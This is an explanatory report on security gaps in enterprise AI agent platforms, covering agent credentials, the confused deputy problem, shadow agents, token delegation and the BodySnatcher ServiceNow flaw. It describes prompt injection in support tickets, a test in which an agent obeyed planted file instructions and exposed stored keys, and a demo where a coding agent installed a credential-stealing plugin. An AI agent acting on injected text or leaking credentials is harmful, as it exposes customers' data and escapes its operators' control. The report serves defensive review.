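# Common security gaps in enterprise AI agent platforms

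## How enterprise agent platforms work and where agents get their authority

An enterprise agent platform is a product on which an organisation builds, runs and connects AI agents that act in its business systems. These agents are programs in which a large language model picks the steps toward a goal and other software carries them out, such as looking up an order, sending an email or changing a record. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Salesforce and ServiceNow all sell such platforms, and many companies use more than one. A sales team may build its agents in Salesforce while the developers build theirs on Amazon's cloud, and each product may keep its own list of the agents it runs. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents across platforms, since its launch in May. This is the vendor's own count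 of registered agents, some of which may well be idle.

An agent can act in a business system only through access that someone gave it, knowingly or not. Most of the security questions about these platforms concern that access.

### Three kinds of platform

Enterprise agent platforms differ mainly in who builds the agents. Low-code platforms are for employees with little or no programming background. One example is Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which the company's *Copilot Studio overview* calls a "graphical, low-code tool". The person building an agent, called the maker, describes it in plain language, chooses its instructions, data sources and tools, tests it, and publishes it to a website, an app or Microsoft Teams.

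Other agents are built into business software that a company already uses. Salesforce, whose main product stores a company's customer records, offers Agentforce. Salesforce's *Get to Know Agentforce Functionality* lists the parts of an agent as its data, a reasoning engine, single tasks called actions, groups of actions called topics, and the channels through which people reach it. An Order Management topic might include actions for finding an order, tracking it and processing a return. Because the agent works with records held in Salesforce, Salesforce's permission settings control what it can access.

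With a cloud runtime, programmers build the agents themselves. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs agents written in any framework and with any model. AWS's *Overview* describes separate services for running agents, storing their memory, connecting their tools, handling identity, enforcing policy, keeping a catalogue and recording activity. Developers can use these services together or separately, so a company can run agents on AgentCore without listing them in the catalogue.

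### One request, from ticket to refund

For example, a hypothetical online kitchenware retailer runs a support agent that reads customers' tickets, queries customer records and sends email. The support agent cannot issue payments, so when a refund looks due, it passes the request to a second agent, which belongs to the finance department and can. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

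The ticket starts the agent automatically, through what the platforms call a trigger. Agentforce agents can also act when a record changes or an email arrives, according to Salesforce. The runtime, the environment where the agent's code executes, opens a session. AgentCore can give each session its own isolated virtual machine, which keeps customers' conversations separate.

The orchestrator then gathers the agent's standing instructions, the text of the ticket and the descriptions of the available tools, and passes them to the model, which interprets language and proposes what to do. In its guide to Copilot Studio's orchestrator, Microsoft describes a planner that produces an ordered list of steps for the runtime to execute. The planner selects a tool largely by how well the tool's name and description match the request, whereas in ordinary software a function's name has no bearing on whether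 it runs. Microsoft therefore warns makers against cryptic names such as "Flow1".

For the kettle, the first step is to find the order. The model can only output a request to use a tool, so it cannot open the customer database itself. The platform carries out the request through a connector, the software that links the platform to an outside system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. AgentCore's gateway service, for example, converts a company's existing programming interfaces into MCP tools that any MCP-compatible agent can use. AgentCore's policy service intercepts each tool call at the gateway to check it before it executes.

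The database accepts requests only from accounts it recognises. An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, holds those accounts and confirms who or what is making a request. AWS says that the company's identity provider limits who can sign in to the agent, while AgentCore manages the credentials the agent uses to reach other services, such as Salesforce, GitHub or Stripe. The agent may therefore use different credentials from the person who signed in, and much can go wrong between the sign-in and the agent's requests.

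The orchestrator adds the returned order record to the model's input, and the model drafts an apology and calls the email tool. For the refund, the support agent has to call the finance agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard way for agents to find and call one another, covers this kind of call. The finance agent uses its own model, tools and credentials to issue the payment. The platform may also save a note about the damaged delivery to memory, which can persist across sessions and which several agents can share. A monitoring service logs the steps.

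### Principals, tokens and permissions

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether that requester may do what it asks. Systems often handle authentication well but authorization badly. The requester is a principal, which is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. A software principal needs a non-human identity, which is an account, key or certificate used by software rather than by a person. One common form is the service account, which a program runs under and which several programs often share. If the retailer's support agent, its nightly stock report and an old mailing script all run under one service account, the database cannot tell them apart, and each has all the access that the other two need.

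Programs usually prove their identity with tokens, so they don't have to store a user's password. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, a program obtains an access token and sends it with every request. The token's scope lists the kinds of access it allows, such as reading customer records without changing them. Until a token expires, anyone who holds it can generally use it. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, issues tokens for its own agents that last up to 60 minutes under one common sign-in method. Tokens for other companies' agents last four hours, and customers cannot currently change that.

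An agent's token can carry the authority of the user, the agent itself, or the person who built the agent, depending on the product and sometimes varying within one product. When an outside agent connects to Salesforce through MCP, Salesforce runs every call as the authenticated user, with the same permissions that user would have in a browser. Workday's agents can use on-behalf-of delegation, in which the token names both the user and the agent. For agents with their own authority, Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced Copilot Studio accounts that belong to the organisation and outlast any one employee's job. In documentation from June 2025, which may have changed since, Microsoft required the actions an agent takes in response to a trigger to use maker credentials, the login of the person who built the agent. At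 the retailer, a stranger's ticket would then set off actions under the login of the employee who built the support agent.

*ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes three separate settings for agents on ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal help desks and workflows. Access control lists (ACLs) determine who may invoke an agent, the chosen identity determines which user it runs as, and role masking limits its permissions while it runs, even when a highly privileged person has invoked it.

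That last setting serves least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule is hard to apply to an agent. The support agent needs only one customer's order to deal with the cracked kettle, but nobody can know in advance whose order tomorrow's ticket will be about, so the easy course is to let the agent read every order. Salesforce advises designing permissions specifically for the agent and warns against basing them on what a human user needs.

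Much of an agent's access is ambient authority, which is permission a program has because of where it runs or the identity it runs under. The program names an object and an operation, the system checks the program's general identity, and the request goes through. The request doesn't specify whom the program is acting for. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses this idea to formally model an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools execute, and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and spreads through the tools in T. Authority often comes from the environment. For example, if a developer leaves a cloud password in the settings of the machine where the agent runs, every tool that executes there can use it, whether or not anyone meant to grant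 that access.

### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

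A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, but no way to specify which to use for each file.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Tymshare did add a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities. A capability is a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her own output file, but she couldn't direct it to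 the billing file because she would have no capability for that file.

The retailer's support agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It can read every customer's record, because any customer may write in. If a customer asks about an order number that belongs to his neighbour, and the database checks only the agent's account, the database returns the neighbour's name, address and purchases. The agent may then put them in an email. Nothing has malfunctioned, since the agent looked up an order as its builders intended, using the access they gave it.

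Hardy also makes a point that applies to agents. The compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. That is tedious for a compiler but possible, because the number of situations is finite.

### Why an agent is harder to check than a script

Nobody can draw up such a list for an agent. A reviewer could read every branch of a refund script, such as a rule for orders less than 30 days old, but the model proposes the support agent's steps only after the ticket arrives. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, quotes Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, telling the company's annual conference in December that agents are flexible because they are "instructed with intentions and goals".

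The same flexibility makes agents hard to test. Developers have mostly tested them on particular scenarios, but Wheatley (2026) points out in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that this cannot cover an agent that handles thousands of unusual tasks a day. Many companies instead have a person approve the important decisions, which leaves the agent waiting. AWS has released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within rules the customer sets. This could be a real improvement on testing case by case, but it proves only that the agent will follow the rules as written. If the retailer's rules let the support agent read any customer's record, the agent can still fetch the neighbour's order without breaking them.

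Microsoft recommends keeping some decisions away from the model. For payments, deletions and other irreversible steps, it suggests a fixed flow that runs step by step with no AI interpretation. For medium-risk work, it suggests a manager approval step or a value limit above which the agent must escalate. The retailer could build its payment step as a fixed flow, but if the model supplies the amount and the payee, the flow starts only after the model has made the important decisions.

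Some of the text on which the model bases its choices comes from outside the company, including support tickets, emails, and the web pages that Agentforce agents can draw on in their searches. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as text in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material to work on. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction. An attacker doesn't need an account at the retailer or a flaw in its software, only a support agent that reads messages from strangers and holds permissions they lack. The attacker can try to supply the agent's whole task, whereas Hardy's user supplied only a file name.

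Goel ran a small test of how readily this happens. He gave an agent based on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, five tools for reading and writing files, running commands, sending web requests and starting automated jobs. He ran it through four scenarios, ten times each without a defence and ten times with one. When files in the agent's workspace contained planted instructions, the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs, and in five of ten after Goel added a filter for suspicious content. When passwords and keys were stored in the agent's environment, it exposed them in all ten runs, and in none after he removed them.

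Goel built these scenarios to illustrate the risks, not to estimate rates in real deployments. With ten runs per condition, the drop from nine to five could be chance. The drop from ten to none is unlikely to be, and it fits his argument that a defence that removes the agent's authority does not depend on recognising a malicious sentence. Salesforce describes a similar control, which hides the topic for refund requests from the agent until the user has passed an identity check. The retailer could do the same to keep unverified users from getting refunds, though a verified customer could still put malicious instructions in a ticket.

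Someone who reviews the security of the retailer's platform thus learns only part of what they need from the agents' instructions and code. The rest they have to get by asking about authority:

1. Which agents exist? The retailer knows of two, but an employee with a low-code builder may have made a third last month.
2. As whom does each agent act: the customer, the employee who built it, a shared service account, or an account of its own?
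3. What may each agent do, and how much of that does its task need?
4. What happens at the handover, when the support agent passes a refund to the finance agent? Does the finance agent receive any evidence of who asked for the money, and does it check?
5. What record remains? If a refund goes to the wrong person, can anyone establish afterwards which agent did what, and under whose authority?

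## Finding every agent, including those nobody registered

A reviewer could check both of the retailer's known agents thoroughly and still miss the one most likely to cause trouble, because nobody reviews the permissions of an agent that isn't on any list.

A shadow agent is an agent running in an organisation without the knowledge or approval of the people responsible for security. The name comes from shadow IT, an older term for the use of software and services without permission. Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, argues that agents make this problem worse because they can act without human oversight, for example by querying databases or changing production records. Unlike an unapproved note-taking app, which mostly stores what people type into it, an unapproved agent with an employee's login can change anything that login has permission to change.

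### Where unregistered agents come from

Many shadow agents start on low-code platforms the company has paid for. Someone in the retailer's marketing department might spend an afternoon in Copilot Studio making an agent that answers questions about stock. The platform lists the new agent, but the security team may never look at the list.

Other unregistered agents are features of purchased software. For example, a vendor might add an agent to its help-desk product, and an administrator might switch it on without thinking of it as a new agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists software with built-in automation as one of the most common places where organisations found unexpected agents. The others were internal scripting environments, language-model platforms and developer-built workflows.

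Staff also install agents, such as OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code, on their own computers. These agents run with the user's permissions, so they can access the files and services the user can.

Agents can create other agents. A developer may ask a coding agent to automate a weekly report, and the agent may write a program that calls a language model every Monday. The developer will probably think of this program as a script. Agents can also add tools that nobody chose individually. In a controlled demonstration by the security company CrowdStrike, Claude Code installed a plugin that set up an MCP server on the same machine, and the server tried to steal credentials whenever the agent used a tool.

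Some unknown agents once had approval. An orphaned agent is one whose owner has left the organisation or no longer has an active account. The register may still list it under the name of someone who can't answer questions about it. A dormant agent is one that nobody uses any more, but people can often still call it. An orphaned agent may still be handling hundreds of requests a day.

Vendors define these terms differently. Microsoft (2026) uses "shadow AI" for consumer applications and standalone agents that staff use without the IT department's knowledge or approval. The marketing department's stock agent would probably fall outside that definition, even if the security team didn't know about it.

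### Ten misconfigurations and a help-desk agent

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers published a list of ten misconfigurations they had found in real Copilot Studio agents. The list doesn't show how common each one is. It includes dormant and orphaned agents, and most of the other faults are more likely to last if nobody reviews the agent.

| Misconfiguration | Effect | Available control |
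|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organisation or broad groups | People with no need for the agent can trigger its actions | Limits on sharing |
| No authentication | Anyone with the link can use the agent | Sign-in by default; administrators can forbid exceptions |
| Risky direct web requests | Requests bypass the checks in standard connectors | Policies that restrict such requests |
| Email whose recipient the model chooses, or that goes to outside addresses | Prompt injection can send internal data to outsiders | Runtime protection, limits on email actions, human approval |
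| Dormant agents, connections or actions | Old access stays open and unwatched | Regular review of the inventory |
| Maker credentials | Every user gets the maker's access | A warning to the maker; administrators can restrict the option |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Anyone who can read the agent's definition can copy them | Storage in a separate vault |
| MCP tools that nobody reviews | Undocumented routes into other systems | IT approval of MCP connections |
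| No instructions for an agent that plans its own steps | The agent drifts or follows hostile text more easily | Built-in injection filters, training for makers |
| Orphaned agents | Nobody maintains the agent or answers for it | Quarantine, then a new owner or deletion |

The controls exist, but customers have to switch on or carry out many of them. None of these gaps is a software bug that Microsoft could patch.

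Microsoft illustrates the list with a help-desk agent. Someone on a support team builds it with simple instructions and connects it to an internal database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information. The maker decides it needs no authentication because only colleagues will use it. The agent goes live with, in Microsoft's words, "No alert. No review." Microsoft says the agent carries more than half of the ten risks.

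Copilot Studio warns a maker who turns off authentication, both while they are building the agent and when they publish it, but by then the maker has already decided that sign-in is unnecessary. Microsoft says security teams rarely get an active signal when such an agent appears. A Defender search for unauthenticated agents finds the example, but only if someone runs the search.

### What each search finds and misses

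No single search covers all these origins, so the reviewer has to combine several. Platform inventories are the easiest place to start. Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* describes a list of every agent made in an organisation with Copilot Studio or the simpler Agent Builder, including drafts. New agents appear within 15 minutes. Each entry shows who created the agent, where people can reach it and how it authenticates them.

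The same list leaves out agents from other Microsoft products, such as SharePoint and Foundry. The Microsoft 365 admin center includes those and agents from outside vendors, but Microsoft says it can show drafts only from Copilot Studio. The two screens therefore give different totals for the same company. For the fixed flows that an agent can call, the Power Platform inventory shows who created the flow, even after someone else has taken ownership. A reviewer looking for flows without an owner could therefore flag one that has a new owner, or miss one whose new owner has left.

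Agents on other companies' platforms are harder to list. Microsoft's registry can import them, but an administrator first has to know that the company uses a platform and connect it. The Agent Registry that AWS (2026) made generally available on August 31 can automatically detect agents on AgentCore across a whole organisation, so agents running there should no longer go unlisted. Somebody still has to create the record for an agent that a developer runs on a rented server elsewhere. A security product's inventory may also depend on registration. The main table for investigating agents in Microsoft's Defender, for example, covers those registered with Agent 365.

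Reviewing OAuth grants can uncover outside services that employees have connected themselves. When a buyer at the retailer lets an online meeting assistant read her mailbox, the identity provider records the application, the user and the scopes she approved. The reviewer can then ask what the applications with the broadest scopes are for. The record doesn't show whether an application is an agent, or how many agents run behind it. An agent that uses an API key, a fixed string that a program sends in place of a login, may leave no grant to review.

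To find unregistered agents, the reviewer can search code repositories, shared folders and configuration files for keys, especially keys to language-model services. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, found that many MCP configurations keep credentials in plain text files, and that about 48% of the MCP servers they reviewed recommended insecure storage. Keys stored this way make an agent easier to find, but the search will miss keys kept in a vault, so the reviewer also needs the vault's access records. Some keys may be left over from abandoned experiments, and only the model provider's usage records will show whether they are still in use.

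Endpoint scans examine laptops, desktops and other devices directly. Microsoft's Defender checks Windows machines for a fixed list of agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, and for the MCP servers they connect to. CrowdStrike (2026) says its Falcon Guardian product lists running and dormant agents on Windows and macOS, along with who deployed each one. These scans can find agents that never connect to an enterprise platform. They can't cover a computer that lacks the scanning software, such as an employee's own laptop, and an agent that a developer wrote from scratch may match nothing on Defender's list.

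Network logs record which machines contact language-model services, how often, and how much data they send. The traffic might come from an agent or from a person typing into a chatbot, although steady requests at three in the morning suggest an agent. Microsoft's Shadow AI page can show traffic for the agents it detects, but only for customers who also use Microsoft's service for routing internet traffic. The retailer's logs won't show the model calls of an agent inside Salesforce, because those calls never cross the retailer's network. They also won't show the calls of an agent whose model runs on a laptop, because those calls never leave the laptop.

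Cloud providers' logs can help find agents running in the cloud, but the coverage has gaps. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Discovery Limitations* says the company's discovery product does not yet support Azure's model logs, so it can list an Azure agent's models and tools but not what the agent has done. AWS's logs don't record an agent's version, so the product can attribute one version's activity to others.

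The last method looks for MCP servers, which give agents access to tools. A scanner sends the protocol's opening message to an address, and an MCP server replies with its capabilities. The scanner can then request a list of tools without using any of them. This finds servers that agents could use, but the reviewer still has to work out which agents use them. A scan from the internet can't reach a company's private network, so the retailer would also have to scan from inside. Even an internal scan misses servers that run as a local process on one person's computer and accept no network connections.

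A single scan also goes out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) measured public MCP servers repeatedly during July 2026, using eleven sources because no single one covered them adequately. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

### How many there are

In September 2026, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a product launch keynote with the case of a Fortune 500 customer. The company had approved 300 AI agents, but when it switched on agent discovery in August, it found 18,000 on its endpoints. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the 18,000 included coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 agents beyond the 300 approved were shadow AI.

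The number depends heavily on what counts as one agent. Microsoft's Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, however many projects the agent works on. By that rule, 6,000 developers with three coding tools each would have 18,000 agents, and the company could have approved all three tools. CrowdStrike may count differently. The 300 might refer to approved products or installations, which would change what the gap means. The example is good evidence that a large company's list can be far from complete, but it can't be used to estimate how many agents other companies have missed.

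BeyondTrust (2026), which sells identity security software, reported in March that the number of agents in enterprise environments had risen 466.7% in a year. Some organisations had well over 1,000 agents, many of them unknown to their security teams. The data come from BeyondTrust's own monitoring product, so they describe only the organisations that use it, and a growth rate gives little indication of how many agents a typical company has. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) gives figures from Reco, another security vendor. Four in five of the AI tools Reco observed ran without IT oversight, and small companies averaged 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees, but many of these tools may not be agents.

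The methods behind counts of MCP servers on the public internet are clearer. Censys, which continuously scans the internet, began looking for these servers on April 24, 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses by April 28, and more than 21,000 servers by May 6. Much of that increase probably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed. Censys classified services by reading the servers' own descriptions, without executing anything. It classed 687 as offering control of the underlying system, for example by running commands, and 43 as managing customer contacts or sales. Some of what it found may be fake. Censys thinks one server that appeared to reveal a company's production keys was most likely a decoy for attackers or an invented test.

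*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 by hand and found only one that was not a real MCP server. Of the 7,973 live servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication.

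Most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a customer-records server meant for a company's internal use, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Its owner presumably made much the same assumption as the maker of Microsoft's help-desk agent.

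Padilla's figure of 91.8% of 414 tested servers is much higher, but it covers all servers without OAuth, some of which may still require a fixed key. In Zhou and colleagues' study, another 29% of servers required a fixed key, so about 70% lacked OAuth. The remaining difference could easily come from how each study found its servers.

Earlier counts were much lower. TrendAI found 492 exposed servers in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later, while Knostic found 1,862 in another scan. That December, SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) cited a figure of about 1,000 servers without authorization controls from the security company Bitsight. The number has surely grown, but these scans used different methods and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show how fast. They also don't measure how many servers are unregistered, since the owner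 of a public server may know about it.

### What a register should contain

Once the reviewer has a list of agents, each one needs an entry in a register. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that creating any agent, on any platform, should trigger the naming of an owner, a statement of purpose and a review of permissions. A usable minimum has six fields, shown here for the retailer's support agent:

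- **Owner:** the head of customer support, by name, with a deputy.
- **Purpose:** answer customers' tickets and pass refund requests to the finance agent.
- **Identity:** the account under which the agent queries records and sends email.
- **Tools:** order lookup, email, and the connection to the finance agent.
- **Data:** customer records, orders and incoming tickets.
- **Expiry date:** six months from approval, after which the agent stops unless the owner renews it.

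The expiry date does the most to prevent orphans, because an agent whose owner has left will stop by itself when the date passes. Without an expiry date, an agent keeps running until somebody remembers to question it, and the person most likely to remember may have left. An automatic stop could disrupt important work, so the owner, the deputy and the department should all get a warning some weeks ahead.

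Software can fill in part of the entry. In the CrowdStrike keynote, Falcon Guardian detected an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with an identity provider without human involvement. Automatic registration like this can record the user, the machine and perhaps the tools, but not the business reason for the agent or how long it will be needed. The register should mark such entries as unapproved, or people will assume that any listed agent has been approved.

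Microsoft's guidance for Copilot Studio covers quarantine, a period of deprecation, and then either a new owner or deletion. For the retailer, with agents on several platforms, the full sequence might be:

1. Quarantine the agent so that nobody can call it, and keep its configuration and logs.
2. Find out what it does and who relies on it, from its owner or the department it came from.
3. If the work is still needed, name a new owner, correct the register entry and review the permissions before turning the agent back on.
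4. If not, announce its retirement and check for other agents or workflows that call it.
5. Revoke its tokens, keys and OAuth grants, and close its connections.
6. Delete the agent, and keep its register entry with the retirement date.

Step 5 is easy to forget. Deleting an agent from a platform doesn't necessarily cancel a key that its maker copied from another system, and anyone who has the key can keep using it. An orphaned agent doing important work needs more care at step 1. If its permissions are modest, assigning a temporary owner may be better than stopping it suddenly. If it can issue payments and nobody can say why, the retailer should stop it and accept the disruption.

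### Banning agents or making registration easy

A company could instead forbid every agent it has not approved. CrowdStrike's product can block unapproved agents on the computers it manages. In August 2026, the preview of Microsoft's Shadow AI page could detect seven kinds of agent but block only OpenClaw, and only on managed Windows devices. A ban is simple to explain, and it gives the security team time when a particular agent proves dangerous.

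The main objection to bans is that they push agent use out of sight. An employee who can't run an agent on her work laptop may run it on her own and email herself the files. The company then loses the endpoint scan and probably the network logs. Columbus describes a "flourishing underground app and skill economy" inside companies, driven partly by employees' fear of losing their jobs to AI. That fear gives people a motive to evade a ban, but the description doesn't measure what they do after one. The Cloud Security Alliance also opposes shutting down experimentation, arguing that the places that produce shadow agents also produce useful work.

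Easy registration doesn't ensure that anyone reviews an agent before it goes live. Copilot Studio agents enter the platform's inventory automatically, so Microsoft's help-desk agent would have been listed within minutes of its creation. It still went live without authentication, because nobody had to check the list first. A register that nobody reads may even do harm if managers take its length as a sign of control. Most organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported high visibility into their agents, yet most had also discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year.

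The retailer would probably do better to automate registration wherever it can, approve low-risk agents quickly, and prohibit only particular configurations. AWS's registry includes an approval workflow, and Microsoft's admin center shows pending requests, so a short review need not cause a long delay. Copilot Studio administrators can, for example, forbid unauthenticated agents across the organisation. That rule would have blocked the help-desk agent as its maker first published it, and the maker could have fixed the problem by leaving sign-in turned on.

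## Establishing whose identity each agent uses

Leaving sign-in on would have controlled who could talk to the help-desk agent, but not whose access the agent used when it queried the customer database. An agent that is harmless under one login can be dangerous under another. For each agent in the register, the reviewer needs to know whose permissions apply to its requests, who appears to be making them, and how to cut the agent off.

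### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | Who appears to be calling | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed user token | The user's | The user | End the user's session, which also signs the user out |
| Maker credentials | The maker's, whoever is using the agent | The maker | Remove the maker's connection or disable the maker's account |
| Shared key or service account | The shared account's | The shared account | Replace the key, which also stops every other program that uses it |
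| Separate agent identity | The agent's own | The agent | Disable that identity |
| On-behalf-of delegation | The user's, within limits set for the agent | The user and the agent | Withdraw the user's grant or disable the agent |

Replaying the user's token is the easiest approach to build. The user signs in, and the agent sends her token with its own requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and argues that delegation should replace it, because the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the user. Agents that operate a web browser through the user's session are an extreme case, since they bypass API controls entirely. Replay's one merit is that it gives the agent no more access than the user has, so a clerk who can't open the payroll records can't open them through the agent either.

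Maker credentials lack that advantage. If the retailer's head of support builds an agent under her own login, a temp on his first day can use it to read whatever she can read. Microsoft warns that this also weakens separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. A clerk who is allowed to enter refunds but not approve them could do both through an agent his manager built.

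According to Microsoft's guidance, Copilot Studio's tools generally use the end user's credentials by default, but certain tools default to the maker's, so the reviewer should check each tool separately. Agents that start automatically need particular attention because a trigger has no end user whose credentials the agent could use. This is probably why Microsoft's 2025 documentation required the maker's login for triggered actions.

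Shared keys are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as principals in their own right. Revoking a shared key cuts off everything that uses it. At the retailer, replacing the key would stop the support agent, the nightly stock report and the old mailing script together, so staff may hesitate when they need to act quickly.

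A separate identity lets the retailer disable the support agent without affecting anything else. However, the request no longer carries the user's identity. If the agent's own account can read every order, the agent remains a confused deputy and can still fetch the neighbour's order for the wrong customer. A separate identity suits work that no particular person has asked for, such as a nightly stock check.

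On-behalf-of delegation identifies both the user and the agent, and it fits most requests that come from one person, but it works less well for groups. An agent in a team's chat channel may serve a finance manager and a temp at once, and South found no popular protocol for agents that several people share. If the agent looks something up with the manager's access, the temp can read the answer too. South advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who receive its output, so in that channel the agent should retrieve only what the temp may see.

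### A token for the cracked kettle

Suppose the customer signs in to her account on the retailer's website before she reports the cracked kettle. Her session then has a token that names her. With on-behalf-of delegation, the support agent exchanges that token for a narrower one:

1. The agent sends the identity provider the customer's token and a credential of its own.
2. The identity provider checks both, and checks that the retailer allows this agent to act for customers.
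3. The provider issues a new token with the customer in the "sub" (subject) claim and the agent in the "act" (actor) claim. A claim is a labelled piece of information inside a token.
4. The agent sends the new token to the order database, which checks both claims before it returns the order.

The two tokens might compare as follows:

| Claim | Replayed user token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
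| "sub": whose authority | Customer 4821 | Customer 4821 |
| "act": who is acting | Absent | Support agent |
| "aud": which system should accept it | All the retailer's customer services | Order database |
| "scope": what it allows | Everything her account allows | Reading orders |
| "exp": when it expires | End of her session | After ten minutes |

The replayed token would also let the agent change the customer's delivery address or close her account, while the delegated token only lets it read orders. If text in a ticket leads the agent to request the neighbour's order, the database can reject the request without detecting that the text is malicious, because the neighbour is not customer 4821.

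This works only if the database checks both claims. A database that checks only "sub" treats the agent as the customer, and one that checks only "act" ignores which customer is asking. Older systems may be unable to read such a token. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that checks the delegated token, then exchanges it for the simple key the old system expects. The gateway would perform the retailer's check, but the database would still receive a shared key, so the retailer would have to close every route around the gateway.

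If the retailer wants the broken kettle back before it pays, the refund may come up two days later, long after the agent's token has expired. A token that lasted a week would solve this but would also give the agent a week's access. With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the agent instead asks the identity provider for approval, and the provider sends a prompt to the customer's phone. Once she approves, the agent gets a new token. South recommends this for high-risk steps but warns that people who get too many prompts start approving them by reflex, so a prompt seems reasonable for a refund but not for every order lookup.

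Many tickets arrive by email, without the customer signing in, so the retailer has no verified customer to put in the "sub" claim. Until the customer signs in, the agent should work under its own identity, with very few permissions. The retailer shouldn't look up the sender's address and treat the matching customer as the user, because knowing someone's email address doesn't prove that you are that person.

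### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow made this mistake in software it supplied to its customers. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, reported the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) on October 23, 2025, and later named it BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside services such as Slack. An outside service can prove its identity to the chatbot with a fixed secret. When ServiceNow added connections that let outside agents reach its own AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret for every customer. Anyone who learned the secret could use it against any customer whose connections were active.

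The secret identified only the outside service, so ServiceNow also had to identify the user. The new connections did this by email address alone, without requiring a password or a second factor such as a code from a phone. Someone with the secret could therefore act as any employee whose email address they knew.

AppOmni judged that these two faults alone posed a fairly small risk, because an attacker could at most have sent support staff misleading messages in a colleague's name. But ServiceNow also gave customers a prebuilt agent that could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and their roles. Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, showed that an outsider could impersonate an administrator and have this agent create an account with full administrator rights.

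Human approval didn't prevent the attack, because the prebuilt agent asked the person in the conversation, who was the impostor, to confirm before it created a record. Approval would have helped only if the request had gone to someone whose identity the system had checked in another way. Customers were exposed even if they hadn't deployed the agent in any chat channel, because an active agent could run without being deployed.

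ServiceNow fixed the flaw on October 30, 2025, a week after the report. It replaced the secret, removed the prebuilt agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves have to install the fixed versions. MITRE published the official catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), on January 12.

Connections and agents that customers have built could still have the same design. AppOmni advises customers to require a second factor when an outside account is linked to a ServiceNow account. This requires changing the account-linking setting and also having the script that links the accounts carry out the check.

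AppOmni calls the flaw "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The technology news site TechInformed uses the more conservative wording of the public record, in which an outsider could impersonate a user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". The two descriptions are compatible, since an outsider impersonating an administrator could create other administrators. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

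AppOmni's ranking is harder to accept. The company sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, and it offers no comparison with other AI vulnerabilities. There is also no known victim, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* includes an assessment in which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. It seems fair to call this a critical flaw that the vendor closed within a week, apparently before anyone used it.

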